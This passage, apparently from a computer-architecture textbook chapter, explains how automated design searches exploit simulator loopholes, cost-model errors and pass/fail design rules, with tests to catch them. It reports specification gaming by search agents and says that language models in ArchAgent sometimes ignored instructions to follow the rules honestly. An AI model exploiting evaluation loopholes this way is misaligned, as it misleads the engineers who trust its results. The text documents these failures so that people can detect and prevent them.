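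There is better evidence for Policy31 than its score. Gupta and colleagues measured its gains on the billion-instruction runs after optimising it on shorter ones, and checked by hand that hardware could implement it. They also switched on its new mechanisms one at a time and found that two of them supplied most of the improvement. The first counts how often the program uses each block and protects the frequently used ones. The second makes the cache bypass new blocks more readily when the miss rate is high. Policy12 exploited bypassing, so it would be useful to report the number of bypassed writes with Policy31's result.

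The largest gain came on recordings of Google's workloads, run on four simulated cores. With prefetching on, Policy62, which took two days to produce, was 8.2 per cent faster than LRU. SHiP, the best earlier policy there, was 2.9 per cent faster than LRU. This margin is wide for the field, but the search and the final test used the same 11 workloads, and the final test covered only 75 million instructions.

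Gupta and colleagues also tuned 13 of Policy31's settings separately for each SPEC program, as an operator might do on a finished chip. This raised Policy31's lead over Mockingjay to about 2.4 per cent. But they tuned and measured each version on the same billion instructions, so the figure shows what tuning can achieve when the future workload is known exactly.

### Writing the lists and planting bad designs

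A policy that bypasses every write takes a few lines of code. Running it should stop with an error in the build that the search will use. If the run finishes with an excellent score, the check is missing from that build. The fix is to write the check so that it stays in every build, which adds about one comparison per decision, and then to run the bad policy again.

Architecture 2.0 warns that a run which does not crash is not the same as valid hardware, so the people who set up a search need to know which illegal states the simulator can really reject. For a cache simulator, the first entries might look like this:

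| Suspected flaw | Deliberately bad design | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A check vanishes in the fast build | A policy that bypasses every write | The run stops with an error |
| Access time does not depend on size | A 4 MiB first-level cache as quick as a 32 KiB one | The simulator rejects it or slows it down |
| The policy's own calculations take no time | A policy that examines every block in the cache before each decision | The simulator rejects it or charges for the delay |
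| Work left over at the end of a run is free | A policy that avoids removing modified data for as long as it can | The result includes the cost of the writes still waiting |
| Impossible settings are accepted | A memory delay of zero cycles | The simulator rejects the setting |

An engineer can find omissions by listing the quantities that the simulator takes as inputs but ought to calculate. If the user types in a cache's access time, a larger cache will be no slower in the simulator, and a search that can change the size will choose the largest cache available. To find checks that the optimised build removes, an engineer can look for assertions in the source code, then run the same designs in the debug and optimised builds and compare the results. The debug build is slow, but most violations of this kind will show up in a short run, and the engineer can also run every finalist in that build.

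Testing a simulator with extreme values is a good way to find illegal states. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search, including one from Robert Feldt. In 1997 he tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the value for the force became too large for the computer to store and wrapped round to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score. A single test at the maximum braking pressure would probably have exposed the fault.

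Another way to test a simulator is to check that its totals balance. Every write that enters a cache must stay there, move to memory or be replaced by a newer write to the same address. A counter for each outcome would have shown that Policy12's totals did not add up. Architecture 2.0 recommends similar limits on bandwidth and latency, as well as comparing results with a second model. It also warns that the protocols that keep several cores' copies of data consistent can contain timing faults so rare that ordinary simulation never triggers them. Finding these faults takes a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states the protocol can reach.

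Fixing one loophole does not show that there are no others. In another anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model the physicists had vetted well. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model and tried again, but the new best arrangements broke a different law of physics. They then gave up the collaboration.

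The lists will be incomplete because they contain only the flaws that somebody suspected. To extend them, operators can run a short trial search and examine the highest-scoring designs for anything that could not work. Lehman and colleagues point out that finding exploits this way is an efficient method of debugging a simulator, and Feldt's experience led him to propose evolutionary search as a way of testing software. Operators should add each exploit to their collection of bad designs and rerun the whole collection whenever someone changes the simulator or the way it compiles.

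These checks are necessary even when the search has been told what not to do. ArchAgent's prompt included notes on the simulator's peculiarities and instructions to follow the rules honestly, but Gupta and colleagues report that the models occasionally ignored the instructions. For the longer term, the researchers recommend simulators that are better verified or closer to the hardware design.

### Free energy and missing walls

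Many of the best-documented exploits come from physics simulators. The faults behind them differ, and so do the tests that would reveal them.

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures out of jointed blocks in the early 1990s. Some of those that had to swim reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, a simple rule for calculating motion from one moment to the next. The basic form of the method assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each time step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

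1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω is the frequency of the bouncing in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. A slow movement with ωΔt = 0.01 gains a hundredth of 1 per cent per step, which is easy to overlook. A rapid twitch with ωΔt = 0.5 gains 25 per cent per step, so after ten steps it has about nine times its original energy. A suitable bad design is a body with a spring and no motor, vibrating as fast as the search's designs can. Its energy should never rise.

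Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution then produced robots of only a few cells. During the long steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the robot upward, and the repeated pushes made it vibrate and drift rapidly across the ground. The team raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on contact and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

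The underlying weakness was that a robot's body determined how accurately the simulator tested it. The search should not be able to change any setting that affects accuracy. Where preventing this is impractical, rerunning the same design with half the time step is a good test. A real way of walking should cover nearly the same distance, but the distance will probably change a great deal if the robot relies on sinking into the ground.

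A simulator can also have correct physics but no boundary around the playing area. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders got a head start in an endless playing area. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and keep running away behind it, so they always won. The researchers enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the new wall, which left the seekers without a ramp to climb. Before training starts, a simple script could push every movable object against every wall from many angles and count the objects still inside.

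Control can also pass to another program at the edge of a simulator. Researchers training agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II saw the rewards rise and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently. One run with an agent that walks off the edge would have revealed this.

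### Checkerboards in structural design

A simulator can also mislead a search when its code has no mistakes. The clearest example is in topology optimisation, which looks for the stiffest structure that can be made from a limited amount of material. The program divides the available space into small squares, called finite elements, and decides which should be solid and which empty. To estimate stiffness, it calculates how the corners of each square move under a load and assumes that the movement inside the square varies smoothly between them.

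Programs of this kind often produced checkerboard patterns of solid and empty squares. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, recall that engineers once thought these patterns were some kind of optimal fine structure. In 1995 Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund compared the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the pattern was stiff only in the model.

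The error is easy to work out. In reality, the solid squares touch only at their corners, so the pattern has almost no stiffness. In the model, squares that meet at a corner share that corner point and can pass force through it. Suppose that a load stretches the whole pattern evenly. Around each shared point are two solid squares, diagonally opposite each other, and two empty ones. The solid squares carry the same stress and pull on the point with equal force in opposite directions, so the point is in balance. The same holds at every other point, which means that an even stretch satisfies all the model's equations. Each solid square then works as hard as it would in a solid sheet. Since half the squares are solid,

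calculated stiffness of the checkerboard = ½ × stiffness of a solid sheet.

The checkerboard appears to have half the stiffness of the sheet in every direction, while parallel bars made of the same amount of material would have it only along their length.

A common technique gives the checkerboard pattern a further advantage. Choosing between solid and empty for thousands of squares is hard, so most programs allow intermediate densities and then penalise them to push the design towards solid and empty squares. In the popular SIMP method, a square with density ρ (between 0 for empty and 1 for solid) has ρᵖ times the stiffness of solid material. If p is 3, half-density material has one eighth of the full stiffness. A checkerboard uses the same amount of material but avoids the penalty because each square is either solid or empty, and its calculated stiffness is one half of the full stiffness,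 four times that of the half-density material.

One remedy is to improve the simulator by using elements with eight or nine points instead of four. These can deform in more complicated ways, so they represent the weak corners better. But they take much more computing time, and with SIMP they prevent checkerboards only if the penalty exponent p is small (below 2.29 in one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples).

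The other remedy is to limit how the optimiser can exploit the error. At each step, the program calculates how much the structure would benefit from a little more material in each square. A filter that Sigmund introduced in 1994 replaces this figure with a weighted average over the square and its eight neighbours. Adjacent squares then get similar figures and tend to gain or lose material together, so the alternating pattern cannot develop. Sigmund and Petersson call the filter very efficient at removing checkerboards, but they admit that it is a heuristic, and that a program that relies on a heuristic may produce the pictures people want without anyone knowing what problem it has solved.

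Bourdin (2001) analysed a filter that smooths the material density itself and proved that, under weak conditions on the filter, the resulting problem has at least one solution. This had been in doubt because, without some limit on fine detail, adding more and smaller holes generally makes a structure more efficient, so no design is the best. Without such a limit, refining the grid from 600 elements to 5,400 may produce a more intricate structure rather than the sharper picture of the same structure that an engineer would expect.

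A simulator error and a missing limit on detail can look alike, but they call for different tests. To check the simulator, an engineer should keep one design fixed and refine the grid. If each square of a checkerboard is divided into 4 elements, then 16, then 64, the checkerboard's calculated stiffness keeps falling, while a plain bar in tension keeps the same stiffness. If a fixed design's stiffness holds steady but the optimiser keeps choosing more intricate designs on finer grids, the simulator may be fine and the optimisation problem needs a limit on detail.

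Sigmund and Petersson warn against a third practice, smoothing the final picture with image processing. This blurs the checkerboard into a plausible grey area but leaves the false stiffness in the results. Many commercial programs did this automatically, so engineers could look at the output without seeing the checkerboard.

### Simulator errors and winning margins

Even a simulator without loopholes may be too inaccurate to support reported gains. In 2001 Rajagopalan Desikan, Doug Burger and Stephen Keckler compared a simulator of the Alpha 21264 processor with a workstation that used the chip. They corrected the simulator until its average error on 21 small test programs was 2 per cent. On larger programs from the SPEC 2000 suite, the same corrections reduced the average error from 40 per cent to a little under 20. They also found that researchers would sometimes reach different conclusions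 about an optimisation if they used a validated simulator.

In 2014 Anthony Gutierrez and colleagues tested gem5, a widely used research simulator, against an ARM development board. After they adapted the simulator to match the board, its predicted running times for SPEC 2006 programs were off by 13 per cent on average, or by 5 per cent when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to cancel.

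By comparison, Gupta and colleagues put a new cache replacement policy's usual lead over the previous best at 1 to 3 per cent, and that lead is shrinking. Mockingjay beat its predecessor by 1.6 per cent without prefetching and 1.2 per cent with it, and Policy31 beat Mockingjay by even less.

Errors that two policies share do not affect their ranking, but with margins this small the errors have to match very closely. Suppose two policies are equally fast in reality, but the simulator overstates the running time by 13 per cent with the old one and by 12 per cent with the new one. The new policy will then appear 0.9 per cent faster (1.13/1.12 = 1.009), which is as large as Policy31's entire lead with prefetching on. The validation studies measured the simulator's error against the hardware on one design at a time, so they do not show how closely its errors match between designs.

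Chance variation also matters at this scale. Wang and colleagues allowed for 2 per cent variation on ChampSim. If each of 19 programs varied independently by that much, their average would still vary by about 0.5 per cent. But a billion-instruction run probably varies less than the very short runs in that study.

The choice of programs can matter more than either. On Google's workloads with prefetching on, Mockingjay was 9.5 per cent slower than LRU, although it had been the best earlier policy on SPEC. In *Agentic Architect*, Blasberg, Kypriotis and Skarlatos (2026) used language models to run another search on ChampSim. Their policy beat Mockingjay by 0.6 per cent across 11 recordings. It was 13 per cent faster than LRU on the five recordings used in the search, but only 0.4 per cent faster on the other six. The difference could be due to overfitting, or replacement policy may hardly affect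 those six. In a separate test, they replaced one recording in the search with another, and the final result was 4 per cent worse.

Their prefetcher is a stronger result. It was about 11 per cent faster than the design it started from, and it did slightly better on recordings held back from the search than on those the search used. That gain is too large to come from a small difference between the simulator's errors on the two designs, but a loophole could produce it. Held-back recordings can expose a design that fits particular programs too closely, but they run on the same simulator and are subject to the same faults. Policy12's writes, for example, would have disappeared on those recordings too.

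## Checking a cost model before a search runs on it

A cost model leaves out much more than a simulator does, but it runs so quickly that a solver can often prove that no permitted design has a lower estimated cost than the one it found. Even if the proof is correct, the design can perform worse than expected.

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, designed a graphics processor together with its software. The chip was a version of Ventus, an open-source processor with many adjustable settings, and had to run a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A solver chose from two families of programs and set 27 hardware properties, within a chip area of 1.11 square millimetres. It minimised clock cycles, relative to a reference design, on the worst of four tasks: reading a prompt of 128 or 512 tokens (word fragments), and writing 16 tokens after a text of either length.

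Ding and Shang ran nine optimisations, and the solver proved every answer optimal. The cost model predicted that the designs would need about 33.3 per cent of the reference's cycles, but a full simulation of the instructions showed that they needed between 79.1 and 89.9 per cent.

The cost model also ranked the designs incorrectly. Some searches changed only the hardware, and others changed hardware and software jointly. A joint search can always keep the original software, so according to the model its best design can't be worse than the best hardware-only design. But when Ding and Shang simulated the reading of prompts, the joint design did worse, with a ratio of 0.899 compared with 0.791 for the hardware-only design.

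### What a proof of optimality covers

Suppose a cost model estimates a program's running time as the larger of its computing time and its data-movement time, because a good program does both at once. Program A computes for 100 microseconds and moves data for 60, so its estimated time is 100. Program B computes for 70 and moves data for 80, so its estimated time is 80 and it ranks first. Now suppose that memory requests also wait in a queue, for 5 microseconds in A and 40 in B, and that nothing else can happen during the wait. The real times are then 105 for A and 120 for B, so A is faster.

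A solver makes the same comparison for a huge number of designs without evaluating each one. It calculates a lower limit on the cost of a group of designs, typically by letting whole-number choices (such as the number of memory banks) take fractional values. If that limit is above the best cost found so far, the solver discards the group. The *solver gap* is the difference between the best cost found so far and the lowest limit among the groups not yet discarded. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that the best design found is optimal, but only under the cost formula, which leaves out queueing time.

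Ding and Shang set out what can still go wrong. If the model's estimate for every design is within ε of the true cost, then

loss ≤ R + P + δ + 2ε,

where the loss is how much worse the chosen design is than the best one. R is the part that arises because the problem description cannot express the best design, P is the part that arises because over-strict correctness conditions exclude it, and δ is the solver gap. The error counts twice because the model may underestimate the chosen design by ε and overestimate the best one by ε.

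A proof of optimality sets only δ to zero. In the Ventus study the model's error reached 0.566 (0.899 minus 0.333), so 2ε is at least 1.13, which makes the guarantee worthless on a scale where the reference design scores 1. Ding and Shang use the four terms only to sort causes, because errors measured on a sample of designs can't establish ε for every design.

The paper doesn't identify which missing costs produced the difference, but another of its experiments suggests two candidates. New software that spent fewer instructions on indexing and memory access reduced the simulated cycles for a 128-token prompt from 812.6 million to 539.8 million. Reallocating the hardware's request queues as well reduced them to 264.1 million. Both costs are evidently large on this chip, and simple formulas for computing and data movement tend to omit them, but it is an inference that they explain the difference.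 Settling the question would require counting the simulator's cycles by cause and comparing each count with the corresponding term in the cost model.

Ding and Shang simulated the ten improvements that their search had made using one of the paper's cost models, and every gain matched the model's prediction exactly. The model covered 12 chips that differed only in register capacity. This is weak evidence for cost models in general, because the model took its program costs from the simulator and a program's cost did not depend on which of these chips ran it. Still, if there are only a few dozen programs to choose from, simulating each one once and giving the solver the results is safer than using a formula.

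### Query planners and the size of a join

Database engineers have the longest experience with this problem. A user asks a database for information without saying how to find it, and a program called a query planner uses a cost model to choose a plan. The plan sets the order in which the database *joins* its tables, or combines them by matching their rows, and the method it uses for each join. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025), an industry review, notes that many current planners are still based on frameworks introduced decades ago, the first of which was IBM's System R.

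A plan's cost depends mainly on how many rows each step produces. The planner must estimate these numbers before it runs anything, and it usually assumes that separate conditions are independent. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for cars of the make Honda and the model Accord. Every Accord is a Honda, so the condition on the make excludes no additional rows.

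Suppose a table lists a million cars, of which one in 10 is a Honda and one in 100 an Accord. Assuming independence, the planner multiplies the two fractions and expects 1,000 cars, but there are 10,000. It then has to join these cars to a table of repairs, 1,000 of which replaced a recalled part found only in Accords. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, estimates the size of a join as

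rows in first input × rows in second input / number of distinct values in the matching column,

using the larger count if the two columns differ. With a million distinct car numbers, the estimate is 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 row. In reality all 1,000 repairs match.

The last step is to look up the garage that did each repair, in a table of 100,000 garages. A nested-loop join compares every row on one side with every row on the other. A hash join builds a lookup table and reads each side once.

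| Step | Estimate | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Find the Honda Accords | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
| Join them to the recall repairs | 1 row | 1,000 rows |
| Find the garages with a nested-loop join | 100,000 comparisons | 100,000,000 comparisons |
| Find the garages with a hash join | 100,001 rows read | 101,000 rows read |

If each operation takes the same time in both methods, the planner chooses the nested loop because its estimated cost is lower by one part in 100,000. The nested loop then takes almost 1,000 times as long as the hash join would have.

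Errors of this size are common in practice. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) tested PostgreSQL and four other systems on 113 queries they wrote for a real database of films. Each query had between 3 and 16 joins. PostgreSQL's estimates were wrong by a factor of 10 or more in 16 per cent of cases after one join, 32 per cent after two and 52 per cent after three. The most accurate system's figures were 15, 25 and 36 per cent. All five systems tended to underestimate.

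To measure the damage from bad estimates, Leis and colleagues modified PostgreSQL to give its planner the true sizes. With its own estimates, about 36 per cent of queries took at least twice as long as with the true sizes, and 5 per cent took over 100 times as long. Most of the queries that did not finish in a reasonable time contained a nested-loop join that the planner had chosen because of a low estimate. Switching off that method, except where an index could speed it up, eliminated these failures and made no query slower. The estimates were as bad as before, but the planner could no longer make the choice that depended on them most and offered almost no benefit.

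An index lets a database find rows by value without reading the whole table, so adding indexes gives the planner more plans to choose from. When Leis and colleagues added indexes, queries generally ran faster, but 40 per cent now took twice as long as they would have if the planner had used the true sizes. The larger set of plans included better ones, but also more whose costs the planner underestimated.

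### Why planners favour the plans they know least about

One remedy is to record the true size of each result when a query runs and use it next time, but this sometimes led to worse decisions in IBM's Learning Optimizer project. Suppose the planner estimates that each of two plans will produce 1,000 rows. It runs the first, which produces 10,000. The second has never run, so its estimate is still 1,000 and it now looks ten times better. The planner switches to it, and if it really produces 50,000 rows, the query becomes slower.

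Database researchers call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". It happens because measurement corrects optimistic estimates only for the plans that the database has tried. Leis and colleagues suspect that similar problems affect many planners based on machine learning. A planner that instead overestimates result sizes in untried plans will stick with a mediocre plan it knows. On SQLStorm, a newer set of queries written with the help of language models, planners tend to overestimate these sizes as joins accumulate.

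Correcting only part of a cost model can also make its estimates worse. PostgreSQL estimates the number of distinct values in a column from a sample, and for large tables the result is often too low. When Leis and colleagues replaced these estimates with exact counts in 2015, PostgreSQL underestimated join sizes even more. The low counts had been raising the join size estimates, which partly cancelled the error from assuming independence.

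For years, standard benchmarks hid much of this because they used artificial data whose values were spread evenly and independently, just as the planners assumed. Any cost model will look more accurate than it is when tested on examples that share its assumptions.

### Better predictions without better choices

Since 2015, researchers have trained many neural networks to predict the running time of a query plan. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learned models with PostgreSQL's formula. On queries about the film database, the learned models had smaller typical errors. Heinrich and colleagues then generated every possible join order for 70 queries, used each model to choose one per query, and added up the real running times of the chosen plans.

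| Method of choosing | Total running time | Excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fastest plan | 446 s | – |
| PostgreSQL's formula | 518 s | 16% |
| Best learned model (Zero-Shot) | 530 s | 19% |
| Worst learned model (QueryFormer) | 830 s | 86% |

None of the learned models beat PostgreSQL's formula on these queries. PostgreSQL's total was already so close to the best possible that the models could improve on it only slightly, though they could still do much worse.

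A model can be fairly accurate and still be useless for choosing a join order. MSCN's typical error was a factor of 2.23, which is respectable for this field. But its input is the text of the query, which is the same whatever the join order, so in one example with 120 possible orders it gave the same prediction for all of them.

Zero-Shot's ranking across all plans matched the real one more closely than PostgreSQL's did, but the plans it chose took longer in total. Heinrich and colleagues attribute this to large overestimates and underestimates for individual plans. A model can also pick the fastest option more often and still be slower in total, because a few very slow choices can outweigh many good ones. When they tested the choice between three join methods, a model called DACE chose the fastest for 82 per cent of the queries about films, against 60 per cent for PostgreSQL, yet PostgreSQL's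 choices took slightly less time in total.

DACE also receives PostgreSQL's own cost estimate as an input. Without it, DACE's success rate fell from 82 to 44 per cent. Anyone replacing a hand-written formula with a trained model should probably keep the formula's estimate as an input, because the formula contains knowledge that the training examples may lack.

### Compilers that time their best candidates

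A compiler for neural networks faces a similar choice. It can divide a matrix multiplication into blocks of different sizes, nest the loops in different orders and spread the work over the chip in different ways. One operation may have billions of versions that give the same answer but run at very different speeds, and compiling and timing each one on the chip would take far too long.

TVM, an open-source compiler, popularised a solution in 2018. It first times a batch of versions on the real chip and trains a model on the results. Training can reward the model for ordering pairs of versions correctly, so it doesn't have to predict their exact times. A search then uses the model to score thousands of versions and picks a few dozen of the most promising. TVM times these on the chip, retrains the model with the new results added, and repeats the search. It returns the fastest version it has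 timed, even if the model predicted that another would be faster.

The repeated timing is necessary because the search soon reaches versions unlike those in the training data. The first batch is largely random, so most of it is slow. The versions the model ranks highest may combine a block size and a loop order that never occurred together in that batch. Such a combination might need more registers than the chip has, which forces the program to keep moving values to slower memory and back. If no version in the training data had this problem, the model cannot have learned how much it slows the program. Timing the version measures the slowdown, and the next round of training includes that measurement.

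Measuring the versions of a program that a cost model predicts to be fast corrects the model's optimistic errors much more reliably than its pessimistic ones. If the model wrongly predicts that a version is slow, the search skips it, so the version is never run on the chip and the error isn't corrected. TVM therefore includes a few random versions in each batch it measures.

Timing programs also shows which prediction errors matter. In another part of their work, Ding and Shang had an AI agent write a family of programs for Nvidia's GB10 chip, along with a formula to predict their running time. The programs performed attention, the step in which a language model refers back to earlier text. The agent developed them on a text of 4,096 tokens, and a solver then used the formula to choose a program for texts of other lengths.

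At 8,192 tokens the formula predicted a running time of about 47 microseconds, but the chip took 138, or 2.92 times as long. FlashInfer, a widely used library of attention programs, also slowed down nearly ninefold between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The data may have outgrown the chip's cache, which a formula developed on the shorter text could easily fail to account for. The error did no visible harm, since the solver chose the same program as before and that program ran within 1 per cent of FlashInfer's time.

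At 512 tokens, the formula led to a bad choice. The solver's program took 7.78 microseconds, while reusing the program from 4,096 tokens took 5.67. Timing both and keeping the faster one would have avoided the mistake and would have required only one extra measurement.

### How a search climbs a surrogate's errors

A surrogate for an engineering design usually has many numerical inputs. A gradient search can calculate how the predicted score changes with each input, then adjust them all at once in the direction that raises the score fastest. It can exploit the surrogate's errors even though it never selects the best of many candidates.

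Suppose a design has 100 settings and only one of them affects the target, which rises by 1 point for each unit of change. The surrogate has learned these slopes with a typical random error of 0.2 points per unit, which seems small beside the real slope of 1. But the gradient search follows all 100 slopes together, and the errors combine to √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. If W is the real slope and E the combined error, a move of one unit in the steepest direction gives approximately

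predicted gain = √(W² + E²) = √5 ≈ 2.2

real gain = W² / √(W² + E²) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

Only a fifth of the predicted gain is real. The other four fifths come from changing 99 settings that have no real effect. The real fraction is W²/(W² + E²), the same form as for the winner of a search through many noisy scores.

This calculation understates the surrogate's likely error because it assumes that slopes stay constant, whereas real improvements tend to run out. A larger cache helps less and less and eventually forces a slower clock, but a surrogate trained only on small caches may predict rising performance well beyond that point. Evolutionary search also ends up at these overestimated designs, even though it doesn't calculate slopes, because it keeps the variants with higher predictions. Conservative training and ensembles of surrogates can reduce the effect.

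In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used evolutionary search to find images that would get high scores from a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Within 50 generations, the search had produced images that looked like static to people but that the network classified as particular digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. Gradient search could fool networks in the same way.

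Experiments by Heinrich and colleagues show how ordinary training data can make an engineering predictor optimistic in this way. Seven learned models had to choose between reading a whole table and using an index, which is quick for finding a few rows but slow for fetching most of a table. For a query that matched nearly every film, reading the whole table took 0.71 seconds and using the index took 1.78 seconds. Five of the seven models predicted that the index would be faster, and four of the seven chose it regardless of how many rows the query matched.

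The mistake comes from the training data, which consisted of plans that PostgreSQL had chosen. PostgreSQL had used an index only where it helped, so the data contained no index scans that were a bad idea. Time limits can have the same effect. If the people collecting the data discard every query that runs for more than 30 seconds, they remove the worst nested-loop joins, and nested-loop joins look good in the examples that remain. Recording such a query as "at least 30 seconds" would keep the evidence that its plan was slow.

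### Ranking near the top, missing costs and unfamiliar designs

Before a long search, an engineer should run a short one on the cost model and put its best 20 or so designs through the reference evaluation, together with a similar number of random designs. The important figure is the real cost of the design that the model ranks first, compared with the real cost of the best design in the sample. Correlation over the whole sample can be misleading. Spearman's rank correlation is

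ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of designs and d is the difference between a design's predicted rank and its real one. If a model puts seven of ten designs in the right places but reverses the top three, Σd² is 8 and ρ is 0.95. For the top three alone, ρ is −1, and the search would choose the third-best design.

Deliberately bad designs can expose what a cost model omits, just as they expose a simulator's loopholes, if each design wastes time, area or energy in only one way. For a graphics processor, one such design might send every memory request to the same bank, so that the requests have to queue. If the simulated cost multiplies but the predicted cost hardly changes, the model is missing that effect. Omissions whose effects the search can increase or reduce need fixing first. The engineer should repeat the ranking test after each correction, since the omission may have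 been cancelling another error.

An engineer can test how a surrogate behaves outside its training range by training it on the smaller designs and predicting the largest, or by leaving one combination of options out of training and testing on it. Holding back a random tenth of the data is not enough, because that tenth resembles the rest. The training data should also include failures for every option the search can choose. *Method Roles* (2026), another chapter of the Architecture 2.0 textbook, suggests checking whether a model has a documented calibration range and whether, outside that range, it returns no prediction or passes the case on. A simple version records the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and sends any design outside those limits to the simulator. This will miss new combinations of values that are each within the limits, so the designs the search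 ranks highest should go to the simulator in any case.

A workload can fall outside the cost model's training range even when the design is within it. Ding and Shang simulated two other small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on the Ventus chips they had optimised for Qwen2.5-0.5B. In 18 tests, these models needed 3.1 to 5.6 times as many cycles as the baseline.

Engineers should apply the same tests to cost models that AI agents write. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on processor-design problems. In one setting, the agents had no simulator and had to predict the performance of their own designs. The most successful agent, which used GPT-5.5, produced designs that beat the baseline by 21 per cent on average, but its performance predictions passed only 15 per cent of the checks.

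## Checking what design rules and layout scores leave out

Unlike a cost model, a design rule returns only pass or fail, even though the risk it is meant to limit changes gradually. If a factory requires 40 nanometres between neighbouring wires, a gap of 41 is slightly less likely to cause a short circuit than a gap of 40, and a gap of 39 slightly more likely. The rule checker passes 40, 41 and 400 alike. A search rewarded for making the chip smaller will therefore shrink every gap to 40, whereas an engineer usually leaves wider gaps where there is room.

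### A million gaps at the minimum spacing

Suppose the printed gap between two wires differs from the drawn gap by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 3 nanometres, and the wires short if the printed gap is below 25 nanometres. A gap drawn at 40 nanometres is five standard deviations from failure, so the wires have about a 2.9 in 10 million chance of shorting. At 50 nanometres, the chance is practically zero.

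Now compare three layouts, each with a million gaps.

| Layout | Expected shorts per chip | Chips with a short | Rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: 10,000 gaps at 40 nm, the rest at 50 | 0.003 | 0.3% | Pass |
| Search: every gap at 40 nm | 0.29 | 25% | Pass |
| One gap at 39 nm, the rest at 50 | 0.0000015 | 0.00015% | Fail |

The rule rejects the safest layout and accepts one that ruins a quarter of the chips. If the wires are 40 nanometres wide, the search has cut the width of each wire and its gap from 90 nanometres to 80, a saving of 11 per cent. Widening every gap to 42 nanometres would add 2.5 per cent to the width and reduce the failures to 0.7 per cent of chips, but neither the score nor the rule rewards this change.

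Manufacturers know that routing programs pack wires tightly, so they test dense patterns before they set a spacing rule. Many also publish wider "recommended" values. The risk is greater when a search reaches several limits at once. If ordinary layouts reach each of three limits independently in 1 place in 100, all three coincide in about one place in a million. If reaching all three improves the score, a search can make the combination normal, and the manufacturer may have little experience with it.

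Researchers do not appear to have published a case in which an automated search lowered a chip's yield by exploiting a rule set in this way. The argument is an inference from how rules work and from evidence that poor layouts can pass them. A small documented case of a search pushing layouts to the edge of what a rule allows comes from Partcl and Hudson River Trading's *macro place challenge 2026*, a contest to arrange the large blocks on a chip without any overlaps. Naveen Venkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* describes placements with blocks so close together that they were legal in the team's own high-precision arithmetic but overlapped once the official scorer rounded the positions. The team added small clearance gaps, as the organisers advised.

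An engineer can look for crowding by measuring how far each feature is from its limit, then comparing the search's final candidates with layouts that the factory has already made successfully. In the example above, the proportion of gaps at the minimum rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The old yield figures therefore no longer apply to the new layout, though this doesn't prove that the layout is bad.

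### Layouts that pass the rules and print badly

Many chip factories print wires using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, several times the width of the narrowest wires. Light from neighbouring shapes overlaps, so whether a gap prints properly depends on everything within roughly a micrometre. A spacing rule usually applies to just two edges or a few nearby shapes. Engineers use the term *lithography hotspot* for a pattern that passes the rules but is likely to print with a break or a short.

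Hotspots are common enough for researchers to train detectors on them. A 2012 contest at ICCAD, a conference on chip design software, included a training set for a 28-nanometre process with 1,204 hotspots and 17,096 harmless patterns. The organisers selected these patterns, so the ratio does not show how often hotspots occur on a chip. Researchers also usually identify hotspots by simulating the printing, so the count depends on another simulator.

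Routing programs that follow only design rules can produce layouts that print less accurately than they could. In 2005 Joydeep Mitra, Peng Yu and David Pan added a fast printing simulation to an industrial router and tested it on 65-nanometre designs. The distance between the intended and simulated positions of printed edges fell by up to 40 per cent. The ordinary router did not optimise for this distance because its rules did not include it.

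Some evidence comes from manufactured photonic chips, which guide light instead of electric current. In *inverse design*, an engineer specifies what a device should do to light and a program searches for a shape that does it, often one that no person would draw. In 2018 Logan Su, Jelena Vučković and colleagues published a design of this kind for a device that separates three wavelengths in an area of about 25 square micrometres. Its peak insertion loss was 1.55 decibels in simulation, meaning about 70 per cent of the light got through, and 2.29 decibels on the manufactured device, or about 59 per cent. Leakage into the wrong channel was below about 3 per cent in simulation and below about 8.5 per cent on the manufactured device.

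Etching rounds small corners and can shift every edge by several nanometres, and a device that relies on precise interference between many reflections is sensitive to both. A minimum feature size ensures that the factory can make a shape, but not that the device will work well if the shape comes out slightly wrong. It is possible to design for both, and in 2020 Alexander Piggott and colleagues reported four inverse-designed devices that a commercial factory had made successfully and that tolerated its normal variation. The sensible test is to simulate each finalist again with all its edges moved outward and then inward by the factory's usual error.

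### A storage limit that no program could check

Some rules are exact but hard to apply to what the search produces. ArchAgent, a system that searched for cache replacement policies, had two such limits. The championship rules capped the memory a policy could use for its own records. The prompt set this cap at 48 kilobytes, with an instruction to the language models to "adhere to it honestly" and a warning of disqualification. A policy also had to stay within about 1,000 lines of code.

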